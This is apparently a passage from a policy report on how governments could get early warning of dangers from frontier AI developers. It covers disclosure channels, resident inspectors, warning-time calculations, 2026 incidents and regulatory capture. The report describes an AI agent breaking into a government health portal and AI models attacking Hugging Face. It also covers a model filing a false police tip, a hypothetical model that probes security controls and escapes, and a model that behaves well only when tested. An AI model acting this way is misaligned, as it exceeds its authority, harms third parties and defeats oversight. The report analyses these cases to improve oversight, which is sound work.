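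A developer shouldn't rely entirely on a law that may expire next week. It can ask CAISI to agree by contract not to pass its reports to regulators for enforcement, and it can mark trade secrets so that the usual exemption from public-records law covers them. A 2002 statute with no expiry date also protects information about critical infrastructure, although AI companies may have trouble qualifying. None of these measures would protect a developer from antitrust or customer lawsuits, and only Congress can provide that protection.

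### Coordinated disclosure

O'Brien and colleagues borrowed their design from computer security, where a researcher who discovers a software flaw tells the maker privately so that it can fix the flaw before criminals learn of it. In their version, "finders" who discover a dangerous ability in an AI model report it to a government coordinator, who passes the information to "defenders" who can act on it.

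Developers, the outside groups they hire, government testers, independent researchers and anyone else who finds a dangerous capability could report it to a single coordinator. Employees could also report there directly, with legal protection against retaliation, and would reach staff who understood AI. The coordinator would check each report, judge its urgency and send it to a working group for that danger. The Energy Department might lead the group on nuclear weapons and CISA the group on hacking. A threat of hundreds or thousands of deaths would go to the president and the National Security Council. If a report fit no group, as with a model that can copy itself to other computers, the coordinator would handle it until someone better suited could take over.

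A report would list the dangerous-capability tests on the model, their results, who ran them and what the developer is doing to reduce the danger. It would also state where the model was trained and how much computing power was used. Developers would leave out the model's architecture, training data and training methods, which a thief could use to build a competitor. O'Brien and colleagues want Congress to require developers to report and to penalize missing or inaccurate reports, but the coordinator could start with voluntary ones.

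They expect 100 to 1,000 reports a year, mostly from five to ten companies, and estimate the cost as follows:

15 staff × $400,000 = $6 million

$6 million + $1.5 million for technology + $0.3 million for outreach + $0.2 million for training = $8 million

This works out to between $8,000 and $80,000 per report. The total cost is low for a national warning system, but it equals four-fifths of CAISI's current allocation.

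In one hypothetical scenario, a developer discovers partway through training that a model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure by itself. The coordinator alerts CISA, which confirms the result, while the company tightens its security. Agencies then use the model to find and repair flaws across several industries. A year later, a hostile country builds a similar model and attacks, but achieves very little. Anthropic did something comparable in spring 2026 with Project Glasswing, though it organised the effort itself, giving selected defenders access to its Mythos model.

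In the other scenario, academic biologists test a developer's biological design tool before release and find that it can design viruses that DNA suppliers' screening would miss. If the developer does not report the finding, the biologists can tell the coordinator. A government laboratory confirms the finding, suppliers improve their screening, and the developer restricts access to the tool.

Both stories depend on attackers not knowing about the danger, or at least being unable to exploit it, while defenders prepare. O'Brien and colleagues accept this. The condition is more likely to hold for an internal model than for one that anybody can download. A few months may be enough to repair software but not to develop a vaccine. The design also relies on somebody running the right test. Several of the experts they interviewed worried that danger could build up through many small improvements,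 none of which would trigger a report. This is a reason for the leading developers to report regularly, even when nothing dramatic has happened.

The paper appeared in June 2024 and built on the Biden administration's reporting rules, which no longer apply. Congress has not created the coordinator, and the software-flaw clearinghouse in Executive Order 14409 would cover only a small part of this work.

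### The AI Threat Fusion Center

Coordinated disclosure moves information mainly from companies to the government. Hersman, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, has proposed an AI Threat Fusion Center that would share secrets in both directions. Hersman used to direct the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon body that deals with weapons of mass destruction. The proposal appeared in July 2026, a few weeks after the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and then let the company restore them. Hersman compares that episode to a pickup game, in which officials and the company made up the rules as they went along.

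The centre would be a permanent body with its own secure rooms, classified computers and cleared staff. Its members would use it every day to exchange classified threat information and sensitive company information. It would also test frontier models against secret knowledge, advise on whether publishing a piece of research would help weapon-makers, and pass on warnings in a crisis. Hersman would begin with biological risks. Companies and agencies already have ways to share information about hackers, at least at the unclassified level, but nothing similar exists for biology.

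Under Hersman's proposal, only a small core of experts would hold clearances, and others would get a one-time read-in when necessary. Most company staff would receive tear lines. Developers and the government would share the cost and lend each other staff, perhaps through temporary postings or the National AI Reserve Corps. A board with members from both sides would govern the centre, so that companies could complain if they kept sending reports and got nothing back.

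To persuade companies to take part, Hersman proposes firewalls that would stop officials from using shared threat data to punish them. The centre would have no role in foreign intelligence collection or domestic law enforcement. Companies that acted in good faith would get protection from liability and, ideally, from export-control penalties. To avoid antitrust trouble, companies would send anonymised data to the centre instead of pooling it among themselves. Hersman's model is the National Counterterrorism Center, which combines intelligence from many agencies under legal limits on how it handles information about Americans.

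The firewall needs more careful drafting than Hersman gives it. If a developer reports that its new model can design a dangerous virus, the report is of little use unless officials may act on it, but letting them use it to block the model's release gives the company a reason to test less thoroughly. A reasonable rule would forbid fines or prosecution based on a prompt and honest report, but allow officials to ask for safeguards and, in an emergency, to use any legal power they have to stop a release. The rule should also let the centre tell the FBI about a customer who is planning an attack, since a complete separation from law enforcement would protect the attacker as well as the company.

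A written firewall may not reassure companies much. The same government that would promise not to misuse shared information has officials who forced the withdrawal in June, and a later administration could change the policy. A statute would be harder to undo. Hersman recognises that some of the export-control relief may need legislation, but wants to start without waiting for a perfect solution.

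Hersman's list of what companies should share covers suspicious users, dangerous prompts, capability findings and foreign attacks, but it omits cases where a model acts against its developer's instructions. A company and the centre would have to add these explicitly. An unclassified coordinator like the one O'Brien and colleagues describe could receive such reports sooner, without the expensive classified infrastructure.

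Hersman hoped agencies would include the centre in the partnerships due by 3 October under the president's June memorandum, but they have not announced such a centre.

### How earlier programmes have done

Auditors have closely examined CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing, which sends technical signs of an attack, such as malicious web addresses, directly between computers. Some of these signs come from classified operations, though the signs themselves are unclassified. The number of participants fell by 56 per cent, from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, according to The Record, while the number of signs they shared fell by 93 per cent. FedScoop's *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* reports that CISA attributed this partly to a single federal partner that had stopped sharing.

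Quality was a problem even when the numbers were high. An audit covering 2019 and 2020 by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found limited progress in improving the information (DHS OIG, 2022). An older audit described in Security Magazine identified a likely cause, which was that the system's fixed data fields often left out how the attackers had worked, and the department kept its classified and unclassified databases apart, so analysts had trouble seeing all the relevant information. DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) found that by September 2025 CISA was meeting the 2015 Act's requirements but had no final plan for the system after the Act expired.

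The Pentagon's cyber programme for defence contractors is a closer match, because its members can receive classified information and report attacks in return. It began as a pilot in the late 2000s. By 2023 about 1,000 of roughly 12,000 eligible companies had joined, even though every eligible company had a clearance and did business with the Pentagon. The following year the Pentagon opened it to contractors without clearances, which made tens of thousands more eligible.

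A related experiment gave internet providers secret NSA data to protect a group of defence companies. A Carnegie Mellon University study of the early results, reported by the Washington Post in January 2012, found that the companies could have caught all but two of 52 cases of malicious activity without the NSA's data. The study is old, and two extra detections could still matter a great deal if either attack was serious. But the companies had strong security teams, much like the leading AI developers, and they already knew most of what the government told them.

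That complaint was common at the time. In a 2010 GAO survey of critical infrastructure companies, 98 per cent expected timely warnings they could act on, but only 27 per cent said they received them to a great or moderate extent. The survey covered few companies and did not separate classified warnings from others.

In 2020 the NSA opened its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center outside the agency's fence, where analysts can talk to companies largely in unclassified terms. The center also offers defence contractors free services, such as blocking known malicious sites. The NSA's AI Security Center is part of the same operation. Hundreds of companies have joined, but membership figures don't show how often the NSA told a company something new. The arrangement is still attractive to AI developers because a security chief can bring along the engineer who runs the system, whatever that engineer's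 nationality.

CISA's equivalent is the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which it founded in 2021. In 2024 the collaborative ran two exercises on AI security incidents, with about 150 participants from government and industry, and in January 2025 it published a guide to voluntary information sharing based on them. Lucas, who took part, praised the first exercise in *Thoughts* but thought that "information sharing" was too broad a goal. A group might include a company's customers, suppliers and competitors, and each would want different things. Lucas suspected that companies already had channels for sharing but saw more risk than benefit in using them. This is one person's opinion, but it fits the low membership of the defence programme.

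CISA may also have less to offer than it did. Daniel told Roll Call that the agency was sending out fewer alerts, which he blamed on staff and budget cuts. An AI developer that joined now might contribute more than it received.

### Nuclear testing with the Energy Department

The Energy Department's work with Anthropic had a much narrower aim and produced something the company could use. A scientist who asks a model whether a particular weapon design would work may reveal a secret by asking. Axios reported in November 2024 that the department's National Nuclear Security Administration had therefore been testing Anthropic's models in a Top Secret computing environment. Its scientists could ask realistic questions there and compare the answers with classified knowledge, without the company's uncleared staff seeing either.

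Getting the lessons back to Anthropic was harder. The scientists listed signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about nuclear weapons from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy, and kept the list at a level that Anthropic's technical staff could read. The list was in effect a tear line for a whole subject. Anthropic used it to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations, and announced in August 2025 that the classifier was about 96 per cent accurate in preliminary tests.

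When Anthropic ran the classifier on real traffic, it wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East. A second check, which looked at the flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's testers, who didn't know it was running. These results come from the company, and they don't show how well the classifier would detect an expert who knew how to disguise a question. Outsiders can't check the classified half of the work.

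The NSA could use the same method for the hacking tests under Executive Order 14409, during the early-access period of up to 30 days. The agency would keep its test questions secret and send back a list of weaknesses for uncleared engineers to fix. Biology would be harder, because much of the dangerous knowledge is already public and no single agency holds the rest. The method is currently of little use for loss of control, because the government has few secrets to contribute on that risk.

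## How much early warning this could give

Liaisons, clearances and briefings are worth the trouble only if they leave officials enough time to prevent a harm or limit it. That time is what remains of the interval between the first sign of danger and the harm, after five delays:

usable warning = time from first sign to harm − (notice + recognise + escalate + transmit + decide)

Someone has to notice the sign, such as an odd log entry, and recognise the danger. That person then has to persuade someone senior to take it seriously. The company or a resident official has to send it to an agency in a usable form, and the agency has to decide what to do. The remaining time must cover the response, and Egan and colleagues point out that effective countermeasures for many AI risks will take time to develop.

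Suppose an internal model begins probing its company's security controls 60 days before it escapes. Staff take 30 days to notice, 5 to recognise the danger and 7 to convince their managers. Telling the government takes 3 days, and the government takes 10 to decide:

60 − (30 + 5 + 7 + 3 + 10) = 5 days

A resident inspector who read the alerts every morning might cut the time to notice the first sign from 30 days to 3, which would leave 32 days of warning. A secure channel that cut transmission from three days to one would leave only 7. If the model escaped two hours after the first sign, neither the inspector nor the channel would help, and the company would have to rely on automatic safeguards such as cutting off the model's internet access.

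### What each measure speeds up

| Step | Liaison | Resident inspector | Clearances and briefings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Rarely, because staff choose what to mention | Yes, with access to logs and alerts | Only when an agency sees the danger first, as with a planned theft |
| Recognise | A little, with technical training | Yes, with technical training | Yes, when a clue makes sense only beside secret information |
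| Escalate | Yes, by giving worried staff someone to tell | Yes, because the inspector needs nobody's permission | Little |
| Transmit | Yes | Yes | Yes, when the information is classified |
| Decide | No | No | Helps the company but not the government |

People can easily underrate how much a liaison would help employees escalate concerns. In the loss-of-control scenario that Wasil and colleagues describe, some employees are worried about the new model but don't know whom in government to contact, or whether anyone would take them seriously. Even a liaison with no right to see anything would give them someone to contact, though they might still doubt they would be taken seriously.

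None of the measures speeds up the government's own decision, and none can produce a warning sign where there isn't one. The model in the same scenario can tell when its developers are testing it, so it might behave well in every test and an inspector might find nothing.

### A chain of chances

A warning through a liaison can fail at any step. The following probabilities are invented, and each is the chance that a step succeeds if the earlier ones did:

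| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| A sign exists before the harm | 0.8 |
| The liaison can see it | 0.6 |
| The liaison recognises it | 0.7 |
| The liaison escalates it | 0.7 |
| The agency acts in time | 0.5 |

0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.5 ≈ 0.12

The chance of a useful warning is about 12 per cent, even though each step has at least an even chance of success. Improving the liaison's access from 0.6 to 0.9 raises that chance to about 18 per cent, while improving the agency's readiness from 0.5 to 0.9 raises it to about 21 per cent. Doing both raises it to about 32 per cent. Because the chances multiply, improving the weakest step, here the agency's readiness, helps most, but the proposals for placing people in companies mostly concern access.

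The calculation leaves out the other ways a government might learn of the danger, such as a whistleblower, a victim, an intercepted message or the company's own report. Suppose these have a 25 per cent chance of bringing the danger to the agency's attention, independently of the liaison. The liaison's chance of doing so is the product of the first four steps, about 24 per cent. At least one route then succeeds about 43 per cent of the time, and the agency acts on half of those occasions:

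| | Agency acts half the time | Agency acts nine times in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Other routes only | 13% | 23% |
| Other routes and a liaison | 21% | 38% |

On these numbers, a liaison adds only about 9 percentage points when the agency is unready, because some of the liaison's warnings would have arrived anyway. A ready agency with no liaison does slightly better than an unready agency with one, because readiness helps the agency use every source of information and a liaison adds just one more source.

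A danger may also give several signs over some months. If three signs each had an independent 12 per cent chance of giving warning, the chance that at least one would do so is about 31 per cent. The chances are unlikely to be independent, though, because a liaison who can't read the logs will miss the third sign for the same reason as the first.

A liaison who reports more freely raises the chance that a serious problem is escalated, but the extra false alarms may lower the chance that anyone acts on it. If liaisons at five companies each sent one worrying report a month, the agency would receive 60 a year, nearly all of them about nothing serious.

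### Four cases from 2026

Several incidents this year make it possible to replace some of the invented delays with real ones, though the dates are patchy:

| Case | Event | Company's discovery | Notice to government | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent in an Australian Medicare portal | 19 June, Australian time | By 12 August | 10 September | 23 September, US time |
| False police tip by a Claude model | July | Within about two months | About two months after the event | October |
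| Withdrawal of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Launch on 9 June | Unclear | Officials already knew of the bypass by 12 June | 12 June |
| Weaknesses in encryption | None; the flaws were always there | "In recent months" | Private talks since summer | 2 December |

### The Medicare portal

Documents tabled in the Australian parliament give an unusually full record of the breach, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets it out day by day. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then turned to a portal for Medicare statistics and broke in around four or five in the morning. It retrieved both public and non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

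OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review covering billions of test and training runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. The two delays add up as follows:

54 days to notice + 29 days to notify = 83 days

(The usual figure of 84 days counts from the American date, 18 June.)

The email went to an inbox for public tips and sat there for almost 36 hours until a daily check. Services Australia confirmed the flaw on 15 September, after a weekend, and told the country's signals intelligence agency the same day. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's reporting, Services Australia did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September, although the company had offered a briefing.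 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach the next day, American time, as The Information's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Government, Prime Minister Says* reported.

A liaison could not have prevented the break-in, because the agent succeeded too soon after its first failed attempt, but could have shortened the 29-day delay. OpenAI wanted to finish its investigation before giving agencies a full account, and later accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. An official who heard about the breach on 12 August could have phoned Canberra that week. But an American liaison would have reported to Washington, so any gain would have depended on officials there passing on the news.

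A reporting deadline could have done almost as well. If OpenAI had been required to tell the victim within 72 hours of discovery, the notice would have arrived by 15 August, 26 days sooner. A 15-day limit would have saved 14 days. Neither rule would have shortened the 54 days before discovery, which made up most of the delay. A resident inspector might have shortened that period, but only with automated tools, since nobody can read billions of runs.

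A named contact at Australia's signals agency would probably have saved most of the five days between the email and the confirmation. An ordinary phone number would have been enough, and neither side would have needed a clearance. Acting Prime Minister Richard Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September, and said Altman did not mention the breach. High-level contact is little use if the executive doesn't know about an incident or doesn't raise it.

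The June breach was also a missed warning of the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced the attack by OpenAI's models on 16 July, four weeks after an OpenAI agent had broken into the Medicare portal. Had OpenAI noticed the breach within a few days, it would have had about three weeks to tighten its test environment. It apparently still had time to act closer to the attack, since in late August it acknowledged that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. In OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, the company apologised and promised to help work out how developers and governments should disclose such incidents.

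### The false police tip

In July Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police system marked it as spam. Fortune and The Business Times reported the incident in October, when the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

The two-month figure combines the time Anthropic took to notice the event with the time it then took to tell the police. A liaison who relied on Anthropic's staff could have shortened only the second delay, so how much a liaison would have helped depends on how long each delay lasted. Any reporting rule should therefore require companies to give the dates when the event happened, when they discovered it and when they first told someone outside the company.

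A false tip that nobody acts on does little harm, and an agency that received a report of it might reasonably have taken no action. Comparing the report with similar incidents would have made it useful as a warning. An office that knew about both this tip and the Medicare breach in August could have seen that agents at two companies were acting on real government websites during internal work, while a liaison at one company would have seen only that company's incident.

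### The June withdrawal

The US government had access to Anthropic's Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 for general use, before ordering the company to withdraw it. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private groups together spent thousands of hours trying to get around the model's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

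*US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) reports that the order came three days after the models launched. Anthropic received it at 5.21 pm on Friday 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model, so the company switched both off for everyone. Anthropic said the government's letter gave no details of the national security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, and said that a demonstration of it had found only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without any jailbreak. The government let the company restore access on 30 June, 18 days after the order.

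Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but some independent security specialists also objected. In Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), researchers warned that defenders might lose tools that Chinese hackers would keep using. One of them, Katie Moussouris, argued that any fix would make the model less useful for defence.

A cleared contact might well have changed the timing. If officials had secret evidence that the jailbreak was worse than it looked, they could have shown it to a cleared Anthropic engineer that evening, and the company could have started on a fix. If they had only the demonstration that Anthropic had reviewed, there was no secret to share, but a technically skilled liaison could have tested the same flaws on other models and told officials the results. Either conversation could have led to a narrower order or shortened the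 18 days, or it might have confirmed that the order was right. Hersman blames the improvisation on the lack of a shared factual basis, which fits both possibilities.

In the chain of chances, this agency's chance of acting would be close to 1. Its weakness was in recognising how serious the danger was, or at least in explaining its judgement to the people who could respond, so speed alone would be a poor measure of readiness.

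### The encryption notice

In the second half of the year, AI companies gave the government much earlier notice of a danger. Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They said they had "promptly reported" the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

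*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics. Private talks had been under way since summer. If they began between late June and late September, the government had 10 to 23 weeks before its public warning on 2 December. The companies will not publish exact discovery dates (The Rupture Brief, *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always*, 2026), so it is impossible to check how promptly they reported.

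The government acted on the information before it told the public. According to Constantin (2026), in *NSA weighs security clearances for AI cryptography work, Reuters reports*, Anthropic has held back its AI cryptography work since October, and Google's work in the area largely stopped in November, both at the NSA's request. The public warning came sooner than the companies had expected.

The government's message was also confusing. The NSA called the discoveries a significant threat to systems protecting sensitive information in its own notice, but in a joint statement with two other federal bodies it found no immediate and widespread threat. Both can be true, since a threat may be significant without being immediate, but a company deciding how urgently to replace its encryption needed clearer guidance.

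A resident official would probably not have given the government much earlier notice, because the companies volunteered it. Cleared staff could have helped if officials wanted to discuss which secret systems relied on the weak mathematics. The case mainly shows that existing contacts can provide months of warning when a company wants to report and the agency understands the report. VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the top models and handle an encryption crisis.

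The companies also had less reason to hesitate than OpenAI had over the Medicare portal. Finding a flaw in widely used encryption demonstrates a model's ability, whereas an agent's break-in exposes the company to blame and perhaps to lawsuits. Designers of a reporting system should therefore expect voluntary channels to work better for discoveries than for misconduct, and should reserve compulsory reporting and inspection mainly for misconduct.

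### Davis-Besse: inspectors on site

NRC resident inspectors were working at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio when corrosion nearly opened a hole in its reactor. In March 2002 workers repairing the reactor's lid found that boric acid from leaking cooling water had eaten through more than six inches of steel. The hot, pressurised water was held back only by a stainless steel lining that was less than half an inch thick and not designed to bear that load.

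The corrosion had gone on for years and left plenty of signs. During a shutdown in April 2000, almost two years before the cavity was discovered, plant staff photographed rust-coloured deposits on the lid. Filters in the reactor building kept clogging with boric acid and rust. NRC inspectors knew about several of these signs but did not recognise what they meant, according to a 2004 GAO review. An NRC task force had already concluded in 2002 that the agency failed to bring together the information it had when assessing the plant.

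The plant's operator made the problem harder to recognize. In 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million and acknowledged that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC about earlier inspections of the lid. The inspectors therefore had incomplete information, but they had seen enough to start asking questions.

The NRC also took too long to decide. After cracks appeared in similar parts at other reactors, it asked the most vulnerable plants in August 2001 to inspect theirs by the end of the year. Davis-Besse wanted to wait until its next refuelling. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down, but the agency let it run until 16 February 2002, 47 days past the deadline. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency did this largely to spare the owner expense, a conclusion the agency's chairman disputed. Nobody at headquarters knew about the cavity yet, so officials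 underestimated the danger.

At Davis-Besse, better access would have helped somewhat, but the weakest step was recognizing what the rust meant. An inspector at an AI company could easily make the same mistake with a security alert that goes off every day and that everyone there has learned to ignore. Resident inspectors need specialists at their home agency who will look at odd findings before they seem serious and can compare them with findings from other companies. The cracks at other plants should have made the rust at Davis-Besse alarming.

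### Silicon Valley Bank: examiners who saw the problem

Supervisors at the Federal Reserve recognised much more of the danger at Silicon Valley Bank, which failed on 10 March 2023. The bank had invested heavily in long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. Most of its deposits were too large for government insurance to cover fully, so customers had a strong reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

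The Federal Reserve's own review, led by its vice chair Michael Barr and published seven weeks after the failure, found that supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses as it grew and had not made it fix known problems quickly enough. In November 2021 supervisors formally criticised its preparations for a loss of cash. In the summer of 2022 they lowered its management rating and began work on an enforcement agreement, which was still unfinished when the bank failed. By then the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. A preliminary GAO review also concluded that regulators had spotted risks but had not escalated them adequately.

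About 16 months passed between the November 2021 criticism and the bank's failure, which should have been ample time. But the final run was so fast that supervisors who waited for unmistakable proof would have received it about a day before the bank failed. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March, and the bank expected them to ask for another $100 billion the next day.

Some bank supervisors told the review that they felt pressure to gather more evidence and reduce the burden on banks before acting. They had strong legal powers and years of access, but still spent nearly all their warning time deciding what to do. A liaison at an AI company would report to an agency with far weaker powers, so there is little reason to expect it to decide faster.

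Davis-Besse and Silicon Valley Bank show that putting officials close to a danger is not enough to make an agency recognise it or act. They can't show how often on-site oversight works, because they are famous for failures of supervision, and no one commissions a national review when a resident inspector spots a leaking valve and the plant repairs it.

### Making the agency readier

The value of 0.5 for the agency acting in time may be too high for loss of control, because no American agency is clearly responsible for it. Raising it would require work unrelated to placing people in companies. Wasil and colleagues recommend a dedicated AI emergency unit, written plans for particular dangers, and "red lines" that would trigger those plans. Egan and colleagues also want officials to prepare policy options before a crisis and to review each incident afterwards.

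A red line works best when it leads to a specific action by a specific person. For example, if a company learned that one of its models had entered an outside computer system, the official on duty could have two hours to make sure the victim knew and to ask the company to suspend the model's internet access. The official would need no new legal power for either step. Another rule could require a technical check of any request to withdraw a released model, completed within 24 hours with the help of the company's engineers. That would have delayed the June order by a day at most, and might have prevented an 18-day shutdown or given Anthropic a reason to accept it.

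Drills would show whether such plans work. Wasil and colleagues recommend holding them regularly. To start a useful drill, the company's managers could plant a harmless fake alert in its monitoring system without telling the security team or the liaison. The organisers would then time each of the five steps separately. If the alert reached the agency in six hours but waited there for nine days, hiring another liaison would be a poor use of money.

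## Regulatory capture

An agency with good emergency plans may still fail to use them if its staff have come to see things the way the company does. Regulatory capture is the process by which an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. It doesn't require bribery, and captured officials usually think they are just being reasonable. There are four main ways it could happen to officials who work with an AI company:

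| Route | What an outsider might notice |
|---|---|
| Social closeness from daily contact | Findings get softer between the first draft and the final report |
| Dependence on the company for expertise and information | Officials clear reports with the company first, or repeat its explanations without checking them |
| Hope of a later job at the company | Staff leave for their hosts, and criticise them less in the months before |
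| Rules written with the largest firms | The rules suit a few companies, and others can't find out what they say |

None of these signs proves capture. An agency may soften a finding because the company corrected a mistake, and an official may show the company a draft so that it can check for trade secrets. Agencies should therefore keep every draft and record who asked for each change.

### Daily contact

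In 2009 the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why the bank's supervisors had missed the dangers that led to the financial crisis. Beim had unlimited access, and the results were to stay secret. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, reports that he interviewed dozens of employees. They described examiners who were afraid to contradict their bosses, and managers who weakened findings until everyone could agree on them. "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in," one supervisor said. Senior officials asked Beim to remove the remark from his report, but he refused.

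Beim had advised the same institution in 1997 to spend more time understanding the banks and to monitor them continuously. The advice was sensible, but it also meant more contact with the banks. He later attributed some of the deference to a natural wish to stay on good terms with people you see every day.

After the 2008 financial crisis, the New York Fed placed more specialists inside the largest banks. One of them, a lawyer named Carmen Segarra, joined its team at Goldman Sachs in late 2011 and secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings. In some of those meetings, the team discussed a deal that helped a Spanish bank look financially stronger than it might have been. The team's leader called the deal "legal but shady". Another examiner worried that pushing too hard would discourage Goldman from disclosing such deals, even though the law required the bank to answer the examiners' questions.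 The team considered sending a letter that expressed concern but demanded nothing, though the recordings don't show whether it did.

Segarra had also concluded that Goldman lacked a policy on conflicts of interest. Her boss spent much of a 40-minute meeting trying to change her mind, and the New York Fed dismissed her the following week, after seven months in the job. It says it dismissed her only for her performance, and it rejects the allegations about its supervision. A judge threw out her lawsuit without ruling on whether the dismissal was retaliation.

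The recordings are weak evidence by themselves, because they cover one team at one bank and some colleagues found Segarra abrasive. But Beim had found the same habits across the institution two years earlier. Former employees also complained about the team at JPMorgan, according to *Senate Hearing 113-570*.

The examiner's fear of discouraging disclosure would be much more reasonable at an AI company, where a liaison sees only what the company chooses to show. The company might share much less after a liaison sends Washington a harsh report.

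### What happens when supervisors move away

The risk of capture doesn't mean that officials should keep their distance from companies. In 1983 the federal supervisor of savings institutions moved a district office from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of its supervisory staff didn't follow. Kandrac and Schlusche used the move as a natural experiment in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021). Institutions in the district had fewer examinations afterwards, and they took more risks and failed more often than similar institutions elsewhere. The loss of experienced staff may explain this better than distance does.

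Gopalan, Kalda and Manela looked more directly at distance in *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* (2021), using the OCC's closure of field offices. Compared with similar banks in the same places, the banks those offices had supervised paid out more cash, relied more on borrowed money and became more likely to fail. If the local examiners had been thoroughly captured, their departure should have made little difference.

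Working closely with a company seems to help officials learn about it but also make them more reluctant to act on what they learn. An AI programme could therefore keep its residents on site to gather information, but have someone at the home agency who doesn't spend time with the company's staff decide how to act on it.

### Depending on the company's knowledge

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let employees of aircraft manufacturers do part of its safety work, because it doesn't have enough engineers to check everything itself. At the time of the 737 MAX crashes, about 1,500 Boeing employees had this role, and the FAA office that oversaw them had a few dozen staff. Boeing paid them, but they were supposed to represent the FAA. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that by November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737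 MAX to Boeing.

Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor reading led flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. A House committee's final report in September 2020 described a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly. The pilot judged the result would have been catastrophic. At least four of the employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency. In a 2016 survey the committee obtained, 39 per cent of the representatives who responded said they had felt undue pressure, and about 29 per cent worried about what would happen to them if they reported it.

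Delegation doesn't always fail, since flying on U.S. airlines became extremely safe under the same system. Boeing withheld information, which might have misled even an independent engineer, but the FAA had delegated so much that it was badly placed to notice what was missing. In December 2020, Congress passed a law that requires the FAA to approve the individual manufacturer employees who act for the agency and forbids manufacturers to interfere with their work.

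Officials who oversee AI are at least as dependent. The company builds the model, designs most of the tests and can explain away a strange result in terms that few people in government could challenge. A resident who reads only the company's summaries would be in much the same position as the FAA. An agency can reduce this dependence by repeating a few important results itself, with its own staff and computers.

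A policy memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) suggests giving the classified tests of models' hacking ability to research centres that the Pentagon already funds, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on fees from the developers whose models they would test. The memo also objects that the NSA director currently helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it. Under the proposal, the director would still decide, but based on the centre's test report.

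The memo suggests planning for $30 million to $75 million in the first year, three to seven and a half times CAISI's annual allocation. The centres would also be less independent of the government than of AI companies, because they would depend on the Pentagon for their income and might be reluctant to contradict it.

### The next job

Bank examiners often leave for jobs at banks. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) used the published CVs of American bank regulators to study these moves and found that more regulators left for industry when enforcement was intense. If regulators were trading leniency for jobs, departures should be most common when enforcement is weak. The finding fits a different explanation, that banks want people who understand strict rules, which gives examiners a reason to enforce the rules well and learn them thoroughly.

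*Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), a related study by Agarwal and colleagues, compared ratings by federal and state examiners, who alternate at many of the same banks on a fixed schedule. Federal examiners lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often. The study found no sign that job prospects explained why state examiners were more lenient. It pointed instead to their greater concern for the local economy and, to some extent, differences in resources.

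Tabakovic and Wollmann found in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018) that patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. The examiners also seemed to favour other firms where they might want to work.

Residents at an AI company may have more in common with the patent examiners. They would deal with one company, which could easily see who had been helpful, and only a handful of frontier developers could hire them later. The gap between government and industry pay is also unusually large. So the evidence from banks shouldn't much reassure anyone designing such a program.

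AI companies are already hiring from the agencies that would brief them. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited intelligence staff to watch for risks among its employees. OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. OpenAI's board includes Paul Nakasone, a former director of the NSA. David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA, sits on Anthropic's national security advisory council.

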